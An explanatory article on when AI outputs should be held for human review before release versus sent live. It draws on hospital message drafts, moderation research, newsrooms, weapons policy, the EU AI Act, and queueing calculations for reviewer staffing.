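# Choosing between human review before release and live autonomous output for AI systems

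## What it means to review an AI output before release

In pre-release review, a person checks an AI system's output and approves, edits or rejects it before it reaches anyone or takes effect. The alternative is live output, which no person checks first. Anyone who deploys an AI system has to choose one or the other, or a mixture, for each kind of output. For example, a hospital has to decide whether a language model may answer patients directly, and a software company has to decide whether a coding system may change a running service without approval. Review gives people a chance to catch errors before they cause harm, but it takes up reviewers' time and delays everyone who needs the output.

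### One reply, three arrangements

Hospitals already face this choice when they answer patients' messages. Patients write to their clinicians through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record, and some record systems now offer the clinician a reply drafted by a language model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafts between 2023 and 2025. The live trials ran mainly in software from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records.

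*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch hospital study, shows one draft beside the reply the clinician sent. The patient had caught norovirus, a stomach bug, and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending the sample after that. The clinician saw that the sample would be tested for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, so advised waiting four weeks and explained what could follow if the value was high.

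That was pre-release review. The draft waited in the clinician's inbox and the clinician changed it, so the three-week advice never reached the patient. Review in this study often meant rewriting. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians in the study sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those, or roughly a quarter of all replies.

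Now suppose the hospital had sent the draft at once and asked a clinician to read it later. This is live output with post-release review, in which a person checks the output after it is sent and can correct or withdraw it. The patient gets an answer within seconds, but it is the three-week answer. A clinician who reads it the next day can send a correction, which works only if it arrives before the patient posts the sample.

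Or the hospital could send the draft after only an automated check, meaning a rule or a second model that passes the output, blocks it or escalates it to a person. A rule that looks for drug names or words such as "chest pain" would have let the norovirus draft through, since the draft is polite and nearly right. A second model might have caught the problem if it had access to the record and could identify which test the clinician had ordered. If the check missed it, no clinician would see the reply unless the patient complained.

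California law distinguishes between AI messages that a healthcare provider has reviewed and those that none has. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025 according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), requires clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their clinical information. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Written messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt, according to the Medical Board of California's analysis of the bill (2024). The Medical Board of California (2026) was still pointing physicians to the requirement this August. Clinics must therefore label live replies, though the bill does not itself forbid them. Because the label must be in the message when it is sent, reviewing the message the next day presumably does not remove the requirement.

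Much then depends on the words "read and reviewed", and a signature is weak evidence that anyone did either. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft that already ended with a line stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message. The physician's own reply was 59 words long.

### The comparison with moderation

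Much of the evidence on holding material for approval comes from online communities, where moderators have faced the same choice for decades. *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, gives the standard account. Moderators can act *ex ante*, using the software to allow some things and prevent others, or *ex post*, punishing the culprit or repairing the damage after something has gone wrong. Acting beforehand lets moderators apply the same rules to everything, but readers receive nothing until the moderators have finished. Acting afterwards saves effort because moderators look only where they need to, but unwanted content may stay up too long.

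*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes postpublication moderation, where a contribution is visible immediately and stays visible until someone changes or removes it, from prepublication moderation, where it must first pass an inspection. The inspection can be done by an algorithm or a person, so the term is broader than human review before release. The paper studied a Wikipedia system that hid edits by less trusted users from readers until someone approved them, and the system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of sight.

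Grimmelmann treated when to check as independent of whether a person or a program does the checking. The same distinction matters for AI systems, because an operator who gives up human review before release can still have a program check outputs before release, a person check them afterwards, or both.

The comparison with forum moderation is fair because in both cases a limited number of people check a stream of items of mixed quality that readers want soon. A reviewer can mistakenly let a faulty item through or block a sound one, which is called a false rejection. But AI output differs from forum posts in at least three respects, and these differences do not all favor the same choice between review and live output.

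One difference between reviewing AI output and moderating people's posts is that the author is a machine. Much of the case against prepublication moderation concerns contributors' feelings. Tran and colleagues describe the worry that people who must wait to see their work appear will lose interest and leave, which a language model will not do. The free-speech objection doesn't carry over easily either. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, describe prevention beforehand as a form of censorship, but a hospital that holds back its own model's draft isn't censoring anyone. Reviewing a model's output also lacks a benefit of moderating people. Grimmelmann expected that community members would learn to check themselves after enough pointed remarks, whereas a model whose draft a clinician rejects may well repeat the mistake unless somebody changes its instructions or retrains it.

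The operator of an AI system also decides how much output there is to review. On a forum, members decide how much to post, and their typing speed limits them, but a bot can write faster. IBTimes UK's *Bot developed using OpenAI GPT-3 poses as human on Reddit* describes an account that ran on an early language model and answered questions unnoticed until a software engineer, Philip Winston, asked how anyone could write such long posts so quickly. At a large New York health system, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response, which gave staff more to read. A hospital can switch off the drafts it does not need, whereas a forum cannot easily tell its members to write less.

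Finally, many AI outputs are private. Any reader of a public post can report it, and Grimmelmann counted everyone who flags a YouTube video among the site's moderators, but a reply to a patient has only one reader, who asked because they did not know the answer. Some developers have nonetheless treated privacy as a reason for less review. *Responsible use*, the guidelines of the Israeli language-model company AI21, barred customers from automatically posting generated text wherever more than 100 people might see it. A person therefore had to check each tweet from a Twitter bot, while a customer-service bot could talk live with any number of customers in separate chats. The rule makes sense for an offensive joke, which does more harm before a crowd, but less sense for medical advice, which can harm its only reader. And if a thousand private chats repeat the same mistake, no outsider can notice.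 AI21 partly addressed this by requiring any application with more than 100 monthly users to give them a way to report harmful text.

### Text and actions

A growing share of AI output consists of actions rather than text for a reader. An agent is an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, by running commands, filling in forms or calling other programs. In the norovirus case, an agent might order the stool test or move the patient's appointment. The operator can hold such an action for review, much as a clinician holds a draft. The software stops before the action, shows a person what the agent is about to do, and continues only if that person approves.

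An agent's action takes effect whether or not anyone has understood it, whereas a written reply has to pass through a reader, who may doubt it or ask again. An agent's steps also depend on one another, so holding one for review can stop everything after it, while holding a letter delays only that letter. Correcting mistakes afterwards is less dependable too. A clinician can always send a second message, but some payments can't be recalled and some deleted files can't be restored.

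OpenAI's rules have moved in the same direction. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and listed medicine among those areas. *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, replaces "decisions" with "actions", which explicitly include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. It does not specify that the review must come before the action, although a later review would be of little use for an irreversible transaction.

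### The four quantities

Whether an operator can sensibly hold outputs for a person depends mostly on four quantities.

The *arrival rate* is the number of outputs entering the review queue per hour, and the *review time per item* is how long a reviewer takes on each one. Multiplying them gives the amount of review work that arrives each hour. If 40 drafts arrive per hour and each takes three minutes to review, two hours of work arrive every hour. One clinician can review only 20 drafts an hour, so the *backlog*, the number of outputs waiting for review, grows by 20 an hour. Three clinicians could review 60 an hour. Their *utilisation*, the arrival rate divided by the most they can review per hour, would be two thirds.

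Reviewers need time to check and correct an AI output as well as read it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its guidance for developers, advises giving reviewers whatever they need to verify an output, such as the original notes beside a summary of them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth College researchers studied 146,000 portal conversations and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. Better models may reduce the work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while replies from two systems built on newer models averaged 1.46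 and 1.41. These scores reflect the clinicians' impressions of effort, as nobody timed the editing.

The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. To measure it, someone must know in advance which outputs are faulty, so researchers usually plant the errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, so a physician who corrected one of them would have a catch rate of 25%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can lower the catch rate.

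*Delay tolerance* is how long an output can wait before it loses most of its value or causes harm by being late. The norovirus patient had weeks before the sample was due, so an answer the next day would have been just as useful. A patient who writes to the same inbox about chest pain cannot wait that long.

Human review helps only if the reviewer checks outputs carefully and the queue clears within the acceptable delay. Operators can also use selective review, which holds only some outputs for a person to check, chosen by risk, by uncertainty or at random.

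### OpenAI's early rules

This choice dates back to the start of the commercial market for large language models. In 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send the model a prompt and receive text back. Each application had to pass a review of how open-ended and risky it was before it could go live. This review covered the application rather than each of its outputs, but OpenAI also listed designs that keep "a human in the loop" among the constraints that could make an application safer.

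OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* asked people who posted the model's text on social media, or demonstrated it to an audience, to "manually review each generation before sharing or while streaming". The page is undated, but its sample disclosure for writers names GPT-3. The policy reminded users that they were dealing with the raw model, whose biased or negative responses OpenAI did not filter, and required a human to take ultimate responsibility for published work. Checking text while streaming is not always pre-release review, because the audience may see the text at the same moment as the person checking it.

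OpenAI ended prior approval for applications first. According to the changelog in its current usage policies, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register applications at all. It would instead monitor for violations by automated and manual means, which in Grimmelmann's terms was a change from *ex ante* to *ex post*.

It is unclear whether the rule about reviewing each generation has ended. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page still lists the sharing policy, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) still require users to follow it. The terms themselves use softer wording: people must evaluate output before using or sharing it, "using human review as appropriate". The guidance for developers recommends human review "wherever possible", especially in high-stakes domains and for code. The remaining firm requirements are narrower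 and depend on the stakes. Besides the rule on high-stakes actions, the 2026 policies bar tools from giving tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". That rule would probably cover the norovirus reply, but it doesn't specify whether a clinician has to read every message before it is sent.

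## Which tasks can wait for a reviewer and which cannot

OpenAI advises using human review "wherever possible," but operators have to work out where it is possible. That depends on how long an output can wait, whether the next output depends on the recipient's reply, how many outputs each reviewer has to check, and whether a reviewer can judge an output faster than they could produce one. Review matters more when a later correction can't undo a mistake, or when a law or professional duty requires a person to be involved. The hardest cases are tasks such as driving, where a mistake can be permanent and nobody has time to check the output first.

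### The six tests

An output can wait for human review only if its time in the queue plus the review itself fits within the delay it can tolerate. That tolerance can vary within a single task. In a patient inbox, for example, some messages are more urgent than others, and the hospital may not know which until a person or a system has read them. An operator who plans around the average message will be too slow for the urgent ones.

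A review delay that is harmless once may be intolerable when it recurs. If a reviewer spends one minute on each reply and a customer's problem takes twelve replies to solve, review adds twelve minutes. The customer has to wait the full twelve because each question depends on the last answer. The same delays build up for an agent that needs the result of one command before it can choose the next. Review doesn't hold up a batch of a hundred summaries in this way, because the model can write the rest while a person checks the first.

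High volume is a problem only if there are too few people to review the output. Review is easier when each output already has a reviewer, as when reporters check summaries of their own stories, but a bank doesn't have someone available to check each card payment.

Review saves labour only if checking every output and fixing the faulty ones takes less time than doing the task by hand. It saves none when reviewers have to work out the right answer for themselves, which may be why the Dartmouth researchers thought that editing a draft could take physicians longer than writing the reply. It also tends to save none in live tasks. For example, a person checking live captions has to listen to the same speech, at the same speed, as a person typing them. An operator may still want review for safety even when it saves no labour.

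Review before release is worth more when a correction can't undo the harm. A software team can usually restore the previous version of its code, so a faulty change may take only an hour to fix. But if the faulty code has already emailed customers the wrong bills, restoring the old version won't recall those emails. Delay can also do permanent harm, so the operator has to consider whether the harm from a late output could be undone.

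Finally, a law, contract or professional duty can require human involvement regardless of the results of the other tests. The exact wording matters, because a duty to approve every output is much heavier than a duty to be able to stop the system.

### Norwegian newsrooms

News summaries do well on nearly all of these tests. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations how much time their staff spend checking AI output. None had measured it, so the times are editors' estimates. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, discloses that he is not a neutral observer. The newspaper group Schibsted Media and its regional daily Bergens Tidende help fund his research centre, and he was preparing a grant application with the third organisation, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom.

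VG, Norway's largest newspaper and another Schibsted title, publishes about 200 articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist does, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

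If VG's own rate is close to that average, the second model keeps about 33 bad or doubtful suggestions a day from reaching its journalists. We can't tell from the rate how many of those were actually faulty, or how many faulty ones got through. But journalists still check last, so a wrong rejection probably leads to little more than another attempt by the model, and they can catch faults that the second model misses.

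Reporters at the newspaper Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. The paper doesn't currently let AI write these, but AI does write a short version of each finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check. The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and that the editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. The development editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point.

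Even on pessimistic assumptions, the AI version saves the reporter time by these estimates. If every check takes two minutes and every fix is a five-minute rewrite from scratch, the average is 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 minutes, less than the three minutes the fastest writer takes. Adding two minutes for the editor brings the total to 4.5, which is quicker than a slow writer but not a fast one. But the editor would presumably also check a summary the reporter had written, so those two minutes wouldn't count against the AI. Across the whole paper, editors would spend at most 40 minutes a day on these checks.

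Reporters can review a summary quickly because they already know what it should say. Trattner contrasts them with office workers. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, rework took up nearly 40% of the time that AI saved. In another, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 American employees reported spending nearly two hours on each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. These are self-reports about longer documents, so they can't be compared directly with the Bergen estimates. Still, it is plausible that review takes longer for people who did not do the original work, because they have to find out what a right answer looks like before judging the AI's.

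A newspaper that moved the checking to a central desk would therefore lose much of the advantage. One person spending two minutes on each of VG's 200 daily suggestions would need nearly seven hours, and would not know the stories.

People in the Norwegian industry disagree about how often AI makes mistakes. The editor at Bergens Tidende reports "almost never hallucinations" (invented facts), and to the paper's knowledge it has never published a critical mistake this way. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common", though she was speaking of AI-generated content in general. *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (Silvola, 2026) reports that Håvard Wannebo, one of two mentors who have advised some 60 newsrooms on AI for Norway's association of local newspapers, has seen serious cases and believes a single bad AI mistake could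 destroy the trust a local paper has worked to earn. Fjell-Ljom's editors tested AI on hundreds of stories and concluded that the model is not enough and the newsroom has to control the workflow (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*). Bergens Tidende shows that checking every item can take little effort, but its experience is weak evidence about newsrooms that organise the work differently.

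### Missile defence

A ship under missile attack has almost none of the newsroom's advantages. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in half a minute. The attacker may send ten missiles, but an operator who needs ten seconds to judge each one can deal with only three in that half minute.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets out how the American military may develop and use weapons that choose their own targets. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so its wording may have changed since. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, expressed concern that a rapid revision might shorten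 testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing would matter most for weapons that fire without a person approving each shot, because nobody can catch their individual mistakes.

The 2023 directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to pre-release review. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon produces live output while a person watches, and its design lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur.

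Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before military units can use it. The directive waives this senior review for operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". The waiver covers only weapons that target equipment rather than people and that defend a staffed installation or crewed craft. These weapons still go through the ordinary approval process.

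This exemption's wording matches two of the tests for review. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a decision. In a saturation attack, the enemy deliberately sends more targets than the defenders can handle, which pushes the operators' utilisation above one. Unlike a newspaper, which can predict roughly how many stories it will publish tomorrow, a ship's captain can't limit the number of incoming missiles, so no fixed number of operators is sure to be enough.

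In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls the gun directly. If there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could. The operator makes one decision that covers every shot until the mode changes. The Navy used the system against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, and Horowitz says it has worked safely for decades.

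The directive does not require human approval of each shot for any autonomous weapon. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the exemption for missile defence waives only an extra review of the weapon by senior officials. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says the phrase "human in the loop" was intentionally left out. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nonetheless said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

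Horowitz suggests that the phrase mixes up two levels of decision. A commander always authorises the use of force, but nobody has to confirm each target. The text supports Horowitz, since an autonomous weapon is by definition one that can choose a target without a person's approval. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, likewise explains that a person has to judge whether using the weapon would be careful and lawful.

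Firing wrongly and failing to fire can both cause permanent harm, because a shot can't be called back and a missile strike on a crowded ship can't be undone. Limiting the exemption to materiel targets reduces the harm from a wrong shot, but materiel includes aircraft, which may have crews.

The exemption also covers more than a shortage of time can justify. Before 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense's exemption covered only the defence of "manned" installations and platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks. The 2023 text added supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against any kind of attack. A gun protecting a drone boat can therefore be fielded without the senior review even if its operator would have time to choose each target.

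### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law on civilian AI also mostly requires that people be able to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's human-oversight rule, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

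Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. It requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Approving each output may be the sensible way to comply in some settings, but an operator could often comply by having someone monitor live output with the ability to stop it.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, is the exception. The system can show a match at once, but the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

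The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The Annex III rules were due on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 fall under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

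The requirement may also become narrower for some products. The amending law (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets the Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where a product's own safety legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this covers.

A bank's obligations under the EU AI Act will depend on what its system decides. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, notes that the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A system that scores loan applicants, who can usually wait for an answer, will therefore need human oversight under Article 14. The credit-scoring rule will not impose that requirement on a system that blocks suspicious card payments, which has to decide within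 seconds.

### Ten tasks compared

The table applies the six tests to ten tasks, listed roughly in order of how well they suit review. The checking time for news comes from estimates by editors at Bergens Tidende, and the missile figure is the half-minute calculated above. The other times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Task | How long it can wait | Does the next output need a reply? | Can a correction undo the harm? | Volume per reviewer | Is judging faster than doing? | Is a person required? |
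|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short version of a news story | Minutes; checks take about 1–4, per Trattner | No | Mostly | Low, as reporters check their own | Yes | By the newsroom's own rules |
| Code merge | Hours to days | No, but later work builds on it | Usually, until the code runs | High if agents write the code | For small changes | By the team's own rules |
| Routine patient message | Hours to days | Sometimes | Only if the patient has not yet acted | Often high | Not reliably | In California, unreviewed messages need a label |
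| Acting on a camera's face match | Minutes, if the person stays in view | No | Not a wrongful detention | Depends on the number of matches | Usually | Two people under Article 14, with exceptions |
| Live customer chat | Under a minute | Yes | Often, for example by refund | High | For simple questions | Depends on the subject |
| Card-fraud decision | Seconds | No | Partly | Very high | Rarely | Not as high-risk credit scoring in the EU |
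| Live captions | Seconds | No | Rarely, as the moment has passed | One programme at a time | No | Varies by country |
| Voice call | About a second | Yes | Often | One call at a time | No | Depends on the subject |
| Missile defence | About half a minute | No | No | The attacker decides | No, in a large attack | An operator must be able to intervene, under the 2023 directive |
| Emergency braking | Less than a second | No | No | One car at a time | No | Varies by country |

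Of the tasks here, only news summaries suit review by almost every measure. Code merges and patient messages can wait, but staffing is a bigger obstacle than time. A software company or hospital may have too few reviewers, or may find that careful review takes as long as doing the work.

Voice calls and live captions cannot wait for a reviewer, even though an operator could in principle hire one checker for each call or programme. The checker would hear every word at the same moment as everyone else, and could correct a sentence only after the listener had heard it or the viewer had read it.

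### Deadlines set by the world and by the operator

In the table, the deadlines for the missile and for the pedestrian who steps into the road are physical limits, while the deadline for the customer-service chatbot is a business choice. The company could have a person check each answer and email it the next day. That would be a different product, and some customers would leave for a competitor that answers at once. But a company that uses the chatbot for this reason has decided that speed is worth more than review, and it should defend that decision on its merits instead of claiming that review was impossible.

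People often benefit from fast answers. A traveller locked out of a booking at the airport can't use an email that arrives tomorrow, but someone asking about next month's bill can. A company could serve the traveller by chat and send the billing question to a slower queue, so urgency for some customers doesn't justify live output for all of them.

The *New York Times* recently took on a deadline of this kind. *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that the newspaper is testing AI summaries in its search with a small group of users. This is apparently the newsroom's first test of AI text that no journalist or editor checks before publication. The newspaper's union wants human checks to be required, and its leader, Jim Luttrell, said that AI summaries had contained embarrassing mistakes every time anyone had used them.

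A reader who types a question into a search box expects an answer within seconds, so nobody has time to check a summary written for that question. But the newspaper could have AI summarize each article in advance, have the reporter check the summary, as reporters do at Bergens Tidende, and show the relevant summaries in the search results. Nobody would check the software's choice of which summaries to show. Readers would get a less direct answer, but a person would have checked every sentence of it.

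Preparing answers in advance could help with chat as well. A company might have staff approve several hundred answers to common questions and let the model choose among them, though it could still choose the wrong one. If none of them fits, the question could go to a person, with an honest estimate of the wait.

When the AI takes an action, the operator can sometimes separate the part that must happen at once from the part that can't be undone. An online shop wants to approve or decline a card payment within seconds, but it may not send the parcel for several hours. A person can review a doubtful order and cancel it before it ships. A shop selling digital gift cards has time for this review only if it holds suspicious orders. Similarly, an agent can fill in a form immediately and leave a person to submit it.

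Captions for a recorded lecture can wait days for a reviewer. A broadcaster could delay a live programme by half a minute so that an editor can fix the captions. The delay would matter little for a speech but more for a football match that viewers are discussing on their phones. In a live meeting, even half a minute is too long. A deaf participant could follow the discussion but not take part in it, because the others would have moved on.

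Some driving decisions can wait for a reviewer. If a car can't tell whether a sign closes the road ahead, it may be able to slow down or stop somewhere safe while a person decides, since stopping is usually acceptable for a short time. Emergency braking can't wait, because the car has to act before anyone could look at the scene.

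## How many outputs a team of reviewers can handle

A review team needs spare capacity even if it can check outputs faster than they arrive on average, because outputs arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. Queueing theory, which engineers first developed to work out how many lines and operators a telephone exchange needed, can be used to calculate how much.

### Load and capacity

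Suppose ten reviewers each take three minutes per item on average. Each reviewer's *service rate* is 20 items an hour, so the team can process 200. If 160 items arrive per hour, utilisation is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. Each hour's items take eight hours of reviewer time, so on average eight of the ten reviewers are busy. Engineers call this number the *offered load*.

At 210 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour. It reaches about 80 items by the end of an eight-hour shift and keeps growing unless fewer items arrive or the team gets faster.

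At 160 items an hour, a queue sometimes forms even though the team has capacity to spare. No queue would form if items arrived at even intervals and each took exactly three minutes, but seven may arrive in one minute and none in the next, and a reviewer may get stuck on a hard one. Reviewers can't work ahead in a quiet minute, because the next items don't exist yet.

By Little's law, the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If 30 items are waiting on average and 180 arrive per hour, the average wait is 30 ÷ 180 of an hour, or ten minutes. The law holds for almost any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order the reviewers work in. Predicting how long the wait would be with more arrivals or fewer reviewers takes a more detailed model.

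### The Erlang C formula

The usual model is Erlang C, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang. It gives the chance that a new item finds every reviewer busy. Call the number of reviewers *c* and the offered load *a*. Then:

- S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!
- T = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)
- Chance of having to wait: P = T / (S + T)

S is the sum of the relative likelihoods of all the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and T is the sum for those in which all of them are busy. With ten reviewers and a load of eight, S is about 2,136 and T about 1,479, so P is 0.41, which means that about two in five items have to wait.

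The average wait, counting items that don't wait at all, is P divided by the spare capacity, which is the team's capacity minus the arrival rate. At 160 arrivals an hour, the average is 0.41 ÷ 40 hours, or about 0.6 minutes. The share of items that wait longer than *t* hours is P × e^(−spare capacity × t). At the same arrival rate, about 0.05% of items wait longer than ten minutes (a sixth of an hour).

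The table repeats the calculation for the same ten reviewers at higher arrival rates. The waits exclude the three minutes of review.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average backlog | Share waiting over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | 0.6 minutes | 2 | 0.05% |
| 180 | 90% | 2 minutes | 6 | 2% |
| 190 | 95% | 5 minutes | 16 | 16% |
| 198 | 99% | 29 minutes | 95 | 69% |
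| 210 | 105% | Grows without limit | Grows by 10 an hour | Nearly all, eventually |

When arrivals rise from 160 to 190 an hour, the work grows by less than a fifth, but the average wait grows eightfold. Spare capacity falls from 40 items an hour to 10, so each chance backlog takes about four times as long to clear, and backlogs also form more often. Hiring an eleventh reviewer at 190 arrivals would cut the average wait from five minutes to about one, and the share of items waiting over ten minutes from 16% to 0.4%. A manager may overlook this benefit because the existing reviewers are idle for 5% of their time, which can look like slight overstaffing.

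The table gives long-run averages. At 198 arrivals, the average wait takes several days of continuous work to approach 29 minutes, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue would have shorter waits than the table shows.

The model also assumes that items arrive independently at a constant average rate, that any reviewer can take any item, and that no reviewer sits idle while an item is waiting. It assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average wait at 190 arrivals would be roughly half as long. If nine items in ten took one minute and the tenth took 21, the average review would still take three minutes, but by a standard approximation the average wait would be about twelve minutes instead of the model's five. An operator who knows only the average review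 time could therefore badly misjudge the wait.

### Peaks

Facebook's engineers decided that such formulas would not work for their moderation queues. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain in *QUEST* that arrival and review rates there change over time and that the number of reviewers does not match the number of arrivals. The engineers instead use a simulator that replays past jobs, with the time each review took and the times when reviewers logged in and out. Managers can use it to test a change before making it, which is useful because hiring and training are hard to reverse.

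In one example, the managers consider moving a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to reviewers in Texas. In the simulation, the move increases review work by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, while available reviewer time stays at 1,660 hours. Utilisation rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround, including the review itself, becomes about seven times as long, rising from 189 seconds to 1,343. Turnaround therefore also rises steeply near full utilisation in a far more realistic model than Erlang C, although this is a simulation and not a measurement of a real change.

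A changing arrival rate can lengthen waits much more than the random variation in arrivals that Erlang C allows for. Suppose the ten reviewers receive 280 items an hour for two hours and 120 an hour for the other six. The average is still 160 an hour, below the team's capacity of 200. But the backlog grows by 80 items an hour during the peak and reaches 160. An item that arrives at the end of the peak waits 48 minutes, and the team takes another two hours to clear the backlog. About half of the day's items wait more than ten minutes, compared with one in 2,000 when the arrival rate is steady.

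AI systems can also produce many outputs at once. If an agent finishes 100 reports at the same moment, the ten reviewers start on the first ten, and the last report waits about 27 minutes. The operator can avoid this delay by running the agent earlier or spreading its work over the day.

How much a peak matters depends on how long the outputs can wait. A 48-minute wait would be fine for a routine patient message but too long for a live chat. If every item can wait until the evening, the team needs only enough capacity to finish the day's total. If items can wait only a few minutes, the operator has to staff for the peak and accept that some reviewers will have little to do at other times.

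### Night shifts, languages and specialists

Headcount overstates how much a team can review. Makhijani and colleagues note that reviewers' productive hours often fall short of their working hours, and that a lack of mouse and keyboard activity gives a rough measure of the difference. If our ten reviewers are productive for six hours of an eight-hour shift, they can process only 150 items an hour on average. With 160 items arriving each hour, their backlog would grow by 10 an hour, although the table shows a wait of only 0.6 minutes. To keep ten people reviewing at all times, the operator needs thirteen or fourteen on shift.

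Night cover multiplies the number of reviewers needed again. Keeping ten people reviewing around the clock takes 240 hours of work a day, or 40 reviewers at six productive hours each. If they work five days a week, it takes 56. An operator can avoid this cost by stopping review overnight. But even if only 10 items an hour arrive during the 16 hours when nobody is working, 160 are waiting in the morning, the oldest for nearly 16 hours. A fully productive team of ten then needs four hours to clear them, because it must also review 160 new arrivals an hour.

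Languages and specialisms divide a team into smaller ones. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Facebook assigns work. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a queue that fits their language and other skills, then gives them the highest-ranked job in it. The reviewer can keep or remove the post, put the job back, or transfer it to another queue. A transferred job also takes up a second reviewer's time.

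Splitting a team lengthens the wait even when the work is divided equally. If five reviewers handle 80 English items an hour and five handle 80 Spanish ones, utilisation is still 80%, but the average wait rises from 0.6 minutes to 1.7 because an English reviewer may be idle while Spanish items are waiting. With ten separate queues, one for each reviewer, the average wait is 12 minutes and 41% of items wait longer than ten minutes.

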